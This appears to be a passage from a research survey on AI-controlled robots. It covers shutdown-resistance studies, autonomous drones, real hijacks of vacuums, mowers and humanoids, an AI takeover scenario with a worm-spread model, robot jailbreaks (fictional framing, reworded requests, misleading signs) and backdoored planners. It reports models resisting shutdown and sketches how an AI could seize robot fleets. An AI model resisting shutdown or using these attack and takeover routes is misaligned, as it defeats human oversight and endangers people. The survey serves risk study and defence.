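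Palisade's researchers found resistance that was harder to remove. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Part of the disagreement comes from wording. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own version of the test and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's instructions. Both groups found that models were very sensitive to how the instruction was phrased, which is a concern for a robot that takes instructions from ordinary customers.

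A commenter on Google DeepMind's post rejected unclear instructions as the explanation. The model had reasoned that it could not finish its task if someone switched it off, and the same reasoning applies to almost any task. Clear instructions outweigh that reasoning today, but the commenter expects it to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. Another replied that a drive to finish one particular task is much narrower than a general drive to survive, for which the test gave no evidence.

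Newer tests suggest that when models don't comply with shutdown requests, it is mostly because they have unfinished work or doubt who is asking. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software agents at work and gave the models a way to check that each request was genuine. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. When they gave a reason, they often said that the request looked suspicious or that the task came first. However, a stated reason doesn't prove a motive, and many responses gave no reason.

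On one set of tasks, Claude Fable 5 obeyed every request to stop with the check in place, but ignored 23% of them without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped too readily, obeying 26 of 32 fake requests hidden in the files it was reading. A robot in a public place would also have to judge which requests to obey, because a stranger telling it to stop might be someone in danger or a thief.

A robot that keeps going is equally dangerous to a person in its path whether it misunderstood its instructions or is trying to survive. The cause matters more for predicting what later models will do. Better instructions could fix a misunderstanding, but a model trying to survive might learn to hide its resistance during tests.

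### Armed drones and military robots

Armies buy drones by the million and attach explosives to them, whereas household robots are few and their makers do not arm them. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Ukraine allocated about €30 billion to buy 9 million drones in 2026, or about €3,300 per drone. That is about 180 drones for every humanoid robot in the world. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, credited drones with 95% of battlefield strikes and called for an "Army of Robots".

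*Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) reports the two sides' own claims about the scale of drone attacks. By those claims, Russia launched 6,421 long-range drones in its night-time attacks in November and Ukraine destroyed 5,284 of them, leaving more than 1,100 that were not destroyed. Russia says it destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in the same period.

Most of the weaknesses of a robot body matter less for a drone that flies once and explodes. It needs only enough power for one trip and doesn't need repairs afterwards. People may see it coming, but often too late to do much about it. It can also hit a building without the hand skills that today's robots lack.

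Unmanned systems vary widely in autonomy. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that today's systems depend on a continuous link to a human operator, and that most fall or drift off course without it. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* covers a capture that Ukraine announced in April. It adds that ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, but cautions that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". In a similar operation in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control.

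Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to hand more control to software. An operator can choose a target and let the drone fly the rest of the way itself, so that losing the radio link no longer ruins the attack. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Taking the midpoint of each range, an army would need between one and two drones for each successful strike, down from nearly seven.

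Letting the drone choose its own target is a further step, and evidence that this has happened has grown this year. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The manufacturer that supplied the technology said it was only a test and that Ukraine never used the system more widely, according to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026).

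A small winged Russian drone crashed into a wall in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

On 2 December, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people and injuring 47. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) quotes the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that jamming had blocked satellite navigation and radio control. The drones relied on their own guidance systems and hit the city more or less at random. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, says that Russia is using AI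 target detection in more of its attacks on Kyiv, and that a jammed drone could hit any building.

Much of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. It is also easier to tell from wreckage that a drone could choose a target than that it did so on a particular flight. Still, several accounts now describe such drones being used in regular attacks. In 2025 Perlo and colleagues wrote that fully autonomous military robots were "not yet widely used in combat". That may still be true of most drones, but it is becoming less reassuring. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition kept a United Nations conference in November from producing a mandate to negotiate a treaty on these weapons.

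The radio link that makes a drone easy to jam also lets people control it. In November, new restrictions on Starshield, a satellite communications service, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. Kryzhanivska cites a report that after three days, every mission that relied on the service had failed. A foreign supplier could therefore stop those missions without touching the drones. An army that makes its drones independent of such links protects them from jamming and supplier restrictions, but gives up a way to call them back.

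Autonomy could also remove a human obstacle to a takeover. A coup normally needs thousands of soldiers to go along with it, but Alt and colleagues argue that a sufficiently automated military could reduce that number to a few people at the top. An AI that controlled the command system might not need even those few people.

Today's drones are far from giving an AI that kind of army. Most need a pilot, who can refuse an order, and all need people to build, transport and launch them. Manufacturers use different software, so access to one type of drone would not automatically give an AI control of the others. Armies also use drones up quickly, so fewer are ready at any one time than the large purchase figures suggest.

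## Hijacking connected robots

An AI that wanted robots would not have to build or buy them if it could *hijack* other people's, meaning take control of them against their owners' will. Security researchers have hijacked vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers, robot dogs, humanoids and cars, usually to warn the makers. Their results give some idea of how many robots an intruder, human or AI, could take over at once and how much harm those robots could do.

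### Ways into a robot

Suppose a family sets up a robot lawnmower by connecting a phone to it over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and sending it their Wi-Fi password. If the mower accepts set-up messages from any phone, a stranger on the pavement can send them too. But the stranger has to be nearby and can take over only one mower.

The family then uses a phone app to tell the mower when to start. The app usually sends the command to the maker's servers, which pass it on to the mower. An attacker can take apart a copy of the app and may find passwords that the maker left inside. Researchers found login details in the app for the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics, according to *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency.

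The mower also downloads new software from its maker. If it does not check where an update came from, an attacker can supply a fake one that replaces the program controlling the motors. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an American government advisory, describes such a weakness in Ecovacs robot vacuums. A robot that takes orders from a language model has a further weakness, because an attacker may be able to word a request so that the model orders something harmful, without breaking into anything.

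The cloud service is the most valuable target because every machine of that make connects to it. When a command arrives, a well-designed service checks who sent it (*authentication*) and which machines that sender may control (*authorisation*). Without the second check, any authenticated user could control every connected machine.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026) describes this mistake at Yarbo, which makes robots that mow lawns and clear snow. Anyone with a valid login could follow every Yarbo robot in the world and send commands to any of them using only its serial number, which the robots transmitted. Even if Yarbo had removed the password built into its app, one customer's stolen login would still have given access to the whole fleet.

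A central service also makes security flaws quicker to fix. The maker can fix the service once and protect every robot that day, whereas a flaw in the robot's own software remains on each robot until its owner installs an update.

### Vacuums, mowers and toys

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Spain, wanted to steer his new DJI vacuum with a game controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. According to Fortune (2026), the servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, and he could watch through their cameras, turn on their microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw, and DJI has reportedly fixed it, according to Semafor's *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers* (2026).

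The flaw in Shark vacuums may have affected far more machines. Each vacuum carries a digital certificate that proves its identity to the cloud service. Tom's Hardware explains that the manufacturer, SharkNinja, had not restricted each certificate to its own machine, so someone who took the certificate from one vacuum could command others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. In 24 hours, a researcher known as tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 machines responded to a command probe (Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*).

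Tokay0 tested the attack on two vacuums he had bought, using one to take control of the other. He did not take over 674,000 vacuums. Control included the camera, map and Wi-Fi password on models that had them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July 2026, more than four months after tokay0 reported it, and owners did not have to install anything.

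In October, Azdoufal also gained access to what appeared to be the entire active fleet of 68,000 Eiliko robots, talking toys made by Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that he could read 13 million conversations and more than 31,000 children's profiles. He also altered the memory of a toy belonging to a reporter from the technology news site The Verge. The toy told the reporter that both parents had died in a car accident and that the Earth was flat, although it still advised against getting into a stranger's car. Azdoufal said an attacker could change every toy at once, but the reported tests altered only the reporter's. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure, and it is unclear whether the company has fixed the flaw.

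A talking toy can do almost nothing with its own motors, but it can also act through people. For example, a child who trusts the toy might unlock a door if it asks.

TechSpot reports that the researcher Andreas Makris gained remote access to about 11,000 Yarbo robots, roughly 5,000 of them in the United States. He could see through their cameras, drive them, and restart one while its owner was using the emergency shutdown. In a demonstration for The Verge, Makris steered a 200-pound mower onto the chest of a reporter lying on the ground (Landymore, in *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man*). Yarbo says it has since made the key security improvements, including stricter access control.

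The people in these cases were researchers or hobbyists, but malicious strangers have also hijacked home robots. In 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities. They shouted racist abuse through the speakers in one home and used a vacuum to chase a dog in another. Ecovacs blamed passwords that customers had reused from other websites. The victims were frightened and lost privacy but were not injured, and a machine weighing a few kilograms can do little worse.

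### Humanoids and robot dogs

In September 2025, Makris and another researcher, Kevin Finisterre, published a flaw that let an attacker use the Bluetooth set-up process to take complete control of four Unitree models: the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, as far as the magazine knows. Nobody published a count of vulnerable robots, but Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that all G1 units had the same built-in encryption key.

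Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May and say the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris was particularly worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing.

The researchers called the flaw *wormable*, meaning that one compromised device can compromise others without human help. An infected robot could look for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over. But the flaw's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), lists only a proof of concept and no real-world attacks. It also marks the flaw as not automatable, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description.

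The risk was low for some owners. A robotics expert at ZHAW, a Swiss university that owns a G1, said that an attacker would have to be in the same room as a robot with its Bluetooth on. ZHAW's *How secure are robots?* reports that the university operated its robot without Bluetooth or an internet connection. According to TechRadar's *Calm down everyone*, the likely spread of an attack depends on how owners configure, update and use their robots.

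In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a new attack on the G1 EDU, the research version of the humanoid. It also began with Bluetooth, but it relied on an authorisation failure like Yarbo's and Shark's. Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme gained control of the computer that handles movement. He warned that an attacker could switch off collision detection, and that the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds, could then badly hurt a child it ran into (Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*).

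This time Laflamme demonstrated one robot attacking another, but he used only two G1s in one room. Unitree had already added the missing ownership check in July, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that this stops the attack in the form he demonstrated. On 1 September Unitree released new robot software that reportedly blocks the rest, though Laflamme has not checked it. Unitree had evidently become better at handling such reports within a year, as it paid Laflamme for his work and he praised its quick response.

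Ghost Robotics has a worse record of fixing security flaws in its Vision 60, a robot that armies and security teams use. INCIBE's October 2025 advisory describes how an attacker could imitate the operator's tablet and take full control of the robot through Wi-Fi or a mobile network. In July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) described three more flaws, in a later version of the app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and trigger or release operational commands such as the emergency stop. An attacker on the local network could also lock out the real operator. Both advisories state that no solution had been reported, and neither gives the number of robots affected or lists any known exploitation.

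### Connected cars

Cars are the heaviest connected machines most people own. In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek hacked a Jeep Cherokee from miles away over a mobile network. They disabled the accelerator while a reporter who had agreed to the test was driving on a motorway, and they disabled the brakes in a car park. Fiat Chrysler knew of no attacks outside the research, but it recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the mobile operator blocked the route the researchers had used.

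A flaw in Kia's web services in 2024 affected millions of cars but gave less control. Starting from a number plate, researchers could locate a car, unlock it and start its engine, but they could not steer or brake it. Kia fixed the problem in about two months and found no malicious use. A similar flaw at Subaru let researchers unlock cars and see where they had been over the past year. Subaru fixed it within a day of hearing about it.

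The difference between the Jeep and the Kia matters for estimating harm. Customers want to unlock and start their cars by phone, so carmakers connect those functions to the cloud. They have less reason to let the cloud turn the steering wheel, and an attacker who wants to steer the car has to get from its internet-connected part to the part that controls its motion. Miller and Valasek did this after studying one model for a long time, and they would have had to repeat much of that work for a different make.

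### How common the flaws are

Famous hacks are a poor guide to robots in general, because researchers write about the attacks that worked. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the database's first figures, which cover data up to 16 November.

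An attacker could exploit 167 of 255 robot-specific flaws (65.5%) over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of the 255, just under half, compared with 90% for flaws in AI software. It judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety. Only eight of the 1,134 records assessed in the wider set involved flaws that required an attacker to touch the hardware.

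Because the database counts flaws rather than robots, these figures do not mean that two-thirds of robots are open to attack. A single record might cover one university prototype or a million vacuums. A flaw with no confirmed fix may also have been repaired, since makers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. The security firm VicOne, which has a commercial interest in showing that robots are insecure, helped build the database, and its researchers organise the group's Robotic Hacking Village, according to CTFtime. Even so, the contrast in confirmed fixes fits the individual cases, in which some makers responded within weeks and others did not respond at all.

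Published flaws also depend on which robots researchers choose to examine. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that people focus on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. A more expensive humanoid may have no published flaws because fewer people have looked for them.

### AI tools that find flaws

AI has made the search for security flaws in robots faster. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) gave their company's hacking agent the names of three consumer robots and no technical documents. A person supervised the agent and stepped in for safety when tests reached the makers' cloud services. The team and its agent identified 38 flaws in about seven hours of active work.

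One target was a Hookii lawnmower. The agent found that all Hookii mowers shared the same login, and that it could use this and a mistake on the maker's server to reach more than 267 connected mowers. The second target was a window-cleaning robot that obeyed commands from any Bluetooth device in range. An attacker might be able to turn off its suction while it was clinging to the outside of a building. The third was a powered exoskeleton, a pair of motors worn to help with walking, and its motor controls were similarly open.

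Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that human experts would have needed about 33 hours for the same three robots, nearly five times as long as the AI-assisted work took. They also write that such discoveries would previously have taken months, which is far longer than their own estimate. For the exoskeleton, a separate human team got similar results in about five hours. The times were approximate, the researchers' company sells robot security, and a few of the 38 findings lacked a working or repeatable demonstration.

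A fivefold saving would still matter a lot to an AI that could run many copies of itself. A hundred copies could examine a hundred robot models in the time one copy takes to examine one, and none would need a salary. The case of Azdoufal's vacuum also suggests that AI helps people who are not security specialists, although he was a professional software engineer.

The same tools can help robot makers, who can give an AI the robot's complete source code, which outsiders usually lack. In work that Anthropic described on 2 December, Claude found 11 of 21 known past bugs when researchers gave it the code with no hints. It also found new flaws, including one in a security chip design and one in Apple's macOS, both of which the developers have patched. None of this was robot software, but a robot maker could run the same kind of search before selling a machine.

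A flaw can remain unrepaired after researchers find it. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, told the researchers that it was not accepting security reports. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose AI agents that would watch a robot for odd behaviour, write a patch and install it within moments, but they have not shown one working. Automatic repair is also riskier on a robot than on a website. A faulty patch might take a website offline for an hour, but it might also stop a mower's blade from switching off when someone lifts the machine.

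Publishing security flaws can also help attackers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite work in which AI systems turned published descriptions of flaws into working attacks at an average cost of $2.77 each. At that price, an attacker could afford to try every published flaw on old robots whose owners never install updates.

### The foothold argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that hijacked robots could help an AI defeat humanity. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their scenario, someone releases a capable AI without safeguards after humanoid robots have become much more agile. The AI hacks the robots to gain "its own physical foothold". It makes several biological weapons and has the robots spread them, which leaves people unable to respond. It then rebuilds infrastructure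 under its control, even if this takes longer than a human lifetime.

They describe this as a simplified baseline and concede that other plans could be quicker and rely less on robots. The argument holds only if the AI can hijack enough robots, keep control of them, and get them to do the work. The published cases support the idea that it could hijack some. Whether it could hijack enough of the right kind depends on which kinds of machines are vulnerable.

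The table sorts the robots by what they could physically do. The Yarbo's weight comes from Consumer Reports and the G1's from Laflamme's estimate. The other weights and all the running times are rough typical figures.

| Machine | Number in a known case | Mass | Force | Mobility | Time or distance on one charge or tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking toy | 68,000 | Under 1 kg | Negligible | Stays where someone puts it | A few hours |
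| Robot vacuum | About 674,000 responded to a probe | 3–5 kg | Could trip someone | One floor of a home | 2–3 hours |
| Yarbo yard robot | About 11,000 | 61 kg, or 104 kg with mower | Could run over and cut a person | Lawns and driveways | 1–2 hours |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | Not published | 41 kg | Lifts a few kilograms; could knock a person down | Indoor floors, some rough ground | About 2 hours |
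| Vision 60 robot dog | Not published | About 50 kg | Carries about 10 kg | Stairs and rough ground | About 3 hours |
| Car | 1.4 million recalled | 1,500 kg or more | Lethal at speed | Roads | Hundreds of kilometres |

Cars stand out among connected robots for their kinetic energy. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 1,800 times as much as a G1 humanoid walking at 2 metres a second. If an AI could steer a million cars at once, it could kill a great many people in an evening without using a humanoid. No known attack has given anyone that kind of control over a whole fleet, and Miller and Valasek's work suggests that it would be hard to get. Even as a weapon, a fleet of cars would give an AI little physical foothold, because cars have no hands to handle a laboratory flask or repair a power line.

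Robot vacuums are numerous but could do little except spy. Robot dogs can carry a small load over rough ground, which might be enough to spread a biological agent, but most have no arms. Of the machines in the table, only the humanoid has hands close to what the scenario needs, and humanoids are still rare. An AI would also need a different security flaw for each manufacturer, and the robots it captured would have only about two hours of battery life.

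### When a flaw spreads from robot to robot

A worm might seem to get around the problem of numbers, because the AI would have to break into only one robot. Whether the infection then grows depends on the average number of further robots that each infected one infects. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases and call it the reproduction number, *R*. For robots it is

R = contacts × chance of success

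*Contacts* means the number of vulnerable robots that come within range of an infected one before someone switches it off or repairs it. Starting from one infected robot, the expected number of new infections in round *n* is Rⁿ. If R is 2, the tenth round brings about 1,000 new infections, provided there are still enough uninfected robots to reach. If R is 0.5, each round is half the size of the one before, and the whole outbreak averages

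1 / (1 − R) = 2 robots

including the original one. An outbreak can grow large only if R exceeds 1. Even then it may die out early by chance, if the first infected robot happens not to meet any others.

Suppose a Bluetooth attack succeeds 30% of the time. A humanoid in a private home might come within range of one other vulnerable robot before its owner notices something odd, so R is 0.3 and an outbreak infects 1.4 robots on average. In a warehouse with 30 identical humanoids, each is within range of 29 others, so R starts at 8.7 and the worm would probably infect nearly all of them.

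To spread further, the worm has to leave the building. The same formula works if each warehouse counts as one unit. If one infected warehouse in ten passes the worm to another, R between warehouses is 0.1, and an outbreak infects 1.1 warehouses on average, including the first. Repair centres and trade fairs would be more dangerous, because robots from many owners mix there and then return to their own sites.

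Updates reduce R because they make some contacts immune. If a share *f* of the robots has the fix, R is multiplied by 1 − *f*. In the warehouse, about 89% of the robots would need the fix before R fell below 1. In private homes, R was below 1 even without the fix.

The 30% figure is invented. Laflamme showed that the attack could spread from one G1 to another, but a test of two robots in one room is too small to establish how often the attack would succeed or how many other robots each one would meet in ordinary use. Unitree's cloud fix has probably reduced the chance of success by the route he demonstrated to nearly zero, because an attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained in some other way.

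A worm that spreads through a flaw in a cloud service can reach robots at any distance. If it could reach 674,000 Shark vacuums and succeeded only once in 100,000 attempts, it would have an R of almost 7. An attacker who controlled the cloud service could command every machine directly, without a worm. For a fleet spread across many homes and cities, a missing authorisation check in the cloud service is therefore much more dangerous than a wormable Bluetooth flaw.

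### What hijacked humanoids would have to do

Today's robots handle objects too unreliably to make a biological weapon, even in a suitable laboratory, and hijacking them would not improve their dexterity. An AI trying this now would have a better chance if it used a deceived technician or a cloud laboratory, along with a paid courier. The attack is therefore the part of the scenario that depends least on humanoids.

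Robots matter much more after the attack, when they would have to replace the workers who keep the AI running. There are far too few humanoids today to do that. Nor would the AI gain much from the patience that Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to it, because a large grid can fail within hours, and the robots need the grid to charge. The AI would need a working supply chain almost immediately, not a few generations later.

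The argument will become stronger if humanoids become common and competent. If several million of them relied on one maker's cloud service, a mistake like SharkNinja's could quickly give an intruder control of a large workforce. Some of those robots would already be working in power stations and factories, so an AI intruder would not have to move them there.

The intruder would still have to keep control of the robots. The maker could shut down its service, and owners could remove batteries or lock doors. SharkNinja took more than four months to act on a private report, but a company whose robots were attacking people would presumably act much faster. An AI might try to prevent that by cutting off the maker's access or by waiting until the attack had disabled the people who could respond. Both approaches require the hijacking to stay secret until the robots move, and with millions of owners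 watching their machines, one early mistake could reveal it.

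## Whether an AI model's refusals hold when it controls a robot

A stranger who can't break into a robot's network may still be able to talk to it. If a language model plans the robot's actions, the safety of people nearby depends largely on the model refusing harmful requests, as its developer trained it to do. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. It usually makes a chatbot produce harmful text, but it can make a robot move in harmful ways, which refusal training is less suited to preventing.

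### Commands that depend on the scene

Refusal training works fairly well for text because the danger is usually visible in the words. Instructions for making a bomb are dangerous whoever asks for them. But when a robot is told to "put the knife down there", the command is safe if "there" is a chopping board and dangerous if it is a cot, and the model has to work out which from a camera image. In Barez's example, a kettle's tilt and flow are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

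Danger can also be spread over several steps. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a study from Binghamton University, describes a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. Each step looks like ordinary housework. If a dozen unrelated steps come between the pouring and the serving, anyone checking the plan has to remember that the cup contains bleach. Errand websites have the same difficulty with tasks that look harmless one at a time.

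*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) separates action safety (whether a movement is physically possible and within set limits) from decision safety (whether it makes sense in context). The bleach plan could pass every action-safety test, because the robot could carry it out without bumping into anything or spilling any bleach.

### The 2024 Pennsylvania study

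*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Pennsylvania, describes the best-known experiment on jailbreaking robots, which tested three systems. Dolphins, a driving model from Nvidia, took video clips as input and produced driving plans. The Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, used GPT-4o as its planner. Unitree's Go2 robot dog had a built-in assistant that apparently ran on GPT-3.5 and accepted only voice requests.

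The researchers chose seven harmful tasks for each system, such as running into a person or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each task five times. Their automated method, RoboPAIR, had one language model write a request and another score the response. A third model checked that the robot could carry out the commands in the response. The first model used the scores to revise its request, for up to ten rounds.

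| System | Plain harmful request | Same movement, with fewer details | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

RoboPAIR succeeded every time, but the results in the middle column are more informative. After a system refused a harmful request, the researchers asked for the same movement again without most of the details that made it harmful. The systems nearly always complied, even though the original request was still in their memory. They seem to have reacted more to the wording than to what the movement would do.

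The harm was mostly hypothetical. Dolphins only wrote plans. The robot dog moved, but it carried no bomb, and "delivering a bomb" meant walking forward one metre and sitting down. Anyone able to strap a bomb to a robot dog could probably also steer it with the ordinary remote control. A jailbreak is more useful to someone who can speak to a robot but cannot otherwise control it, such as a hospital visitor.

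The Go2 robot dog's language model could also switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance, and the researchers got it to do so. The robot would then walk into whatever was in its path. Better refusals would only partly fix this, because the model should not have had access to that switch, and a hardware interlock would prevent that access.

### Tests on newer models

In June 2026 Barez, a researcher at Oxford, described work with American colleagues in which AI-controlled robots refused direct commands to hurt someone but complied when the request was framed as film dialogue. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places to put an explosive.

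Barez's Oxford article gives no success rates, and it probably doesn't describe a new experiment. He had just published *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) with the Pennsylvania team. That paper argues that robots need several layers of safeguards that take context into account. GRASP Lab's announcement of the paper, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), traces the film example to earlier research that the paper cites. Barez's article is therefore weak evidence that newer robots have the same problem.

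*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. A Purdue University team collected 590 images of scenes that a robot or self-driving car might face and paired each with one harmful and one harmless instruction. Five models, asked to accept or reject each instruction, rejected 88–98% of the harmful ones and accepted 95–99% of the harmless ones.

The researchers then attacked Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robots, which had rejected the fewest harmful instructions. Placing the request in a made-up context, such as a fictional test environment, worked 1–47% of the time, depending on the set of images. In the 2024 study, a ready-made template had worked 86–94% of the time. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but newer models may have become better at resisting crude tricks.

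The models have not become good at judging consequences. When the researchers described the harmful act in harmless-sounding words, the Gemini model accepted 94–100% of the requests on four of the six image sets, and 29% and 37% on the other two. Across all 590 images, it accepted about three-quarters of the requests.

However, Yeke and colleagues counted any acceptance as a success for the attacker, and no robot moved. A robot that accepts a vague, harmless-sounding request might go on to do something harmless. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated home by checking what the robot had done by the end. With GPT-4o as the planner, harmless-sounding requests led to the intended harm 32% of the time, compared with 48–55% for the other four kinds of attack. Rewording a request is very effective at getting it accepted,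 but the robot doesn't always go on to do the intended harm.

Some of these attacks also failed because the simulated robot was not very capable. Across all kinds of attack, an average of 48% caused the intended harm, but the robot completed only 65% of safe tasks. If the harmful tasks were about as difficult as the safe ones, the model must have complied with roughly 74% of the attacks (48 ÷ 65). A more capable robot would therefore do more harm even if the model refused just as often.

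### Signs and speech

An attacker may not need to speak to the robot. Many robots and self-driving cars use models that process images and text together, so they can read words on anything their cameras see. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports research showing that such systems can mistake this text for instructions. Van der Hoeven's *Misleading Environmental Text Poses Security Risks for AI-Enabled Robots, Researchers Find* explains that the text could be on a sign, a poster or another object, and that the attacker needs no digital access to the machine.

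A robot can't simply ignore written words. A delivery robot, for example, has to read door numbers and obey a notice that says the pavement is closed. It needs to distinguish information about the world from orders that only its owner should give, and the notice is a bit of both. An attacker's poster also stays up after the attacker leaves and could affect every robot of the same type that passes.

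An attacker can speak to any voice-controlled robot within earshot, including someone else's. The clearest demonstration is still the 2024 study, in which researchers attacked the Go2 by reading requests aloud into its phone app. A robot could obey only its owner's voice, but Li and colleagues include speaker verification, the software that would recognise the owner, among the systems that attackers can target.

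### Hidden triggers

The attacks described so far target a model that works as its developer built it. A *backdoor*, by contrast, is a harmful behaviour that someone has trained into the model in advance and that stays dormant until a particular word or phrase appears. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for robot planners. The Binghamton team presented this attack and its PROTEA defence at a 2026 robotics conference, according to *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026).

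The attack doesn't change the main language model. A robot company may use a general model on a central server and adapt it to a job, such as kitchen work, by training a small add-on with examples of that job. An attacker who supplies some of the examples, or does the training, can teach the add-on to produce a harmful plan whenever the trigger appears.

Al Nahian and colleagues tested backdoors in seven openly available models. With a trigger present, the models produced the harmful plan 97–100% of the time. Without one, they produced normal plans at least 99% of the time, and in a simulated home they completed ordinary chores about as often as models with no backdoor. A company that tested its robot only on everyday tasks would probably not notice the backdoor. The researchers also tested a real robot arm, which was supposed to serve an apple but instead used a toy knife on a toy hand.

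Gaining access to a company's training process is much harder than speaking a jailbreak to a robot, but a compromised add-on would affect every robot that used it, whereas a spoken jailbreak usually affects only one. The largest models in the experiment had about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards, so the attack might work differently on a much larger model.

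### How RoboGuard checks a plan

Because a model's own refusals are unreliable, several groups have built separate checks on the commands it sends to the robot. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such check, RoboGuard, built by much the same team that developed the 2024 attacks.

RoboGuard uses a second language model that never sees the user's request, so the user can't talk it round. It receives general safety rules such as "do not physically harm anyone", a list of the robot's commands and a map of the objects and people the robot has detected. From these it writes constraints for the current scene in a formal notation called temporal logic. If the map shows a person and a doorway, it might write

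G(¬goto(person))
G(goto(doorway) → F(¬goto(doorway)))

G means "always", F means "at some point" and ¬ means "not". The first line forbids the robot from going to the person. The second lets it enter the doorway only if it later leaves, so that it doesn't block the exit. An ordinary program, not a language model, then compares the robot's plan with the constraints step by step. If the plan breaks a constraint, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that doesn't.

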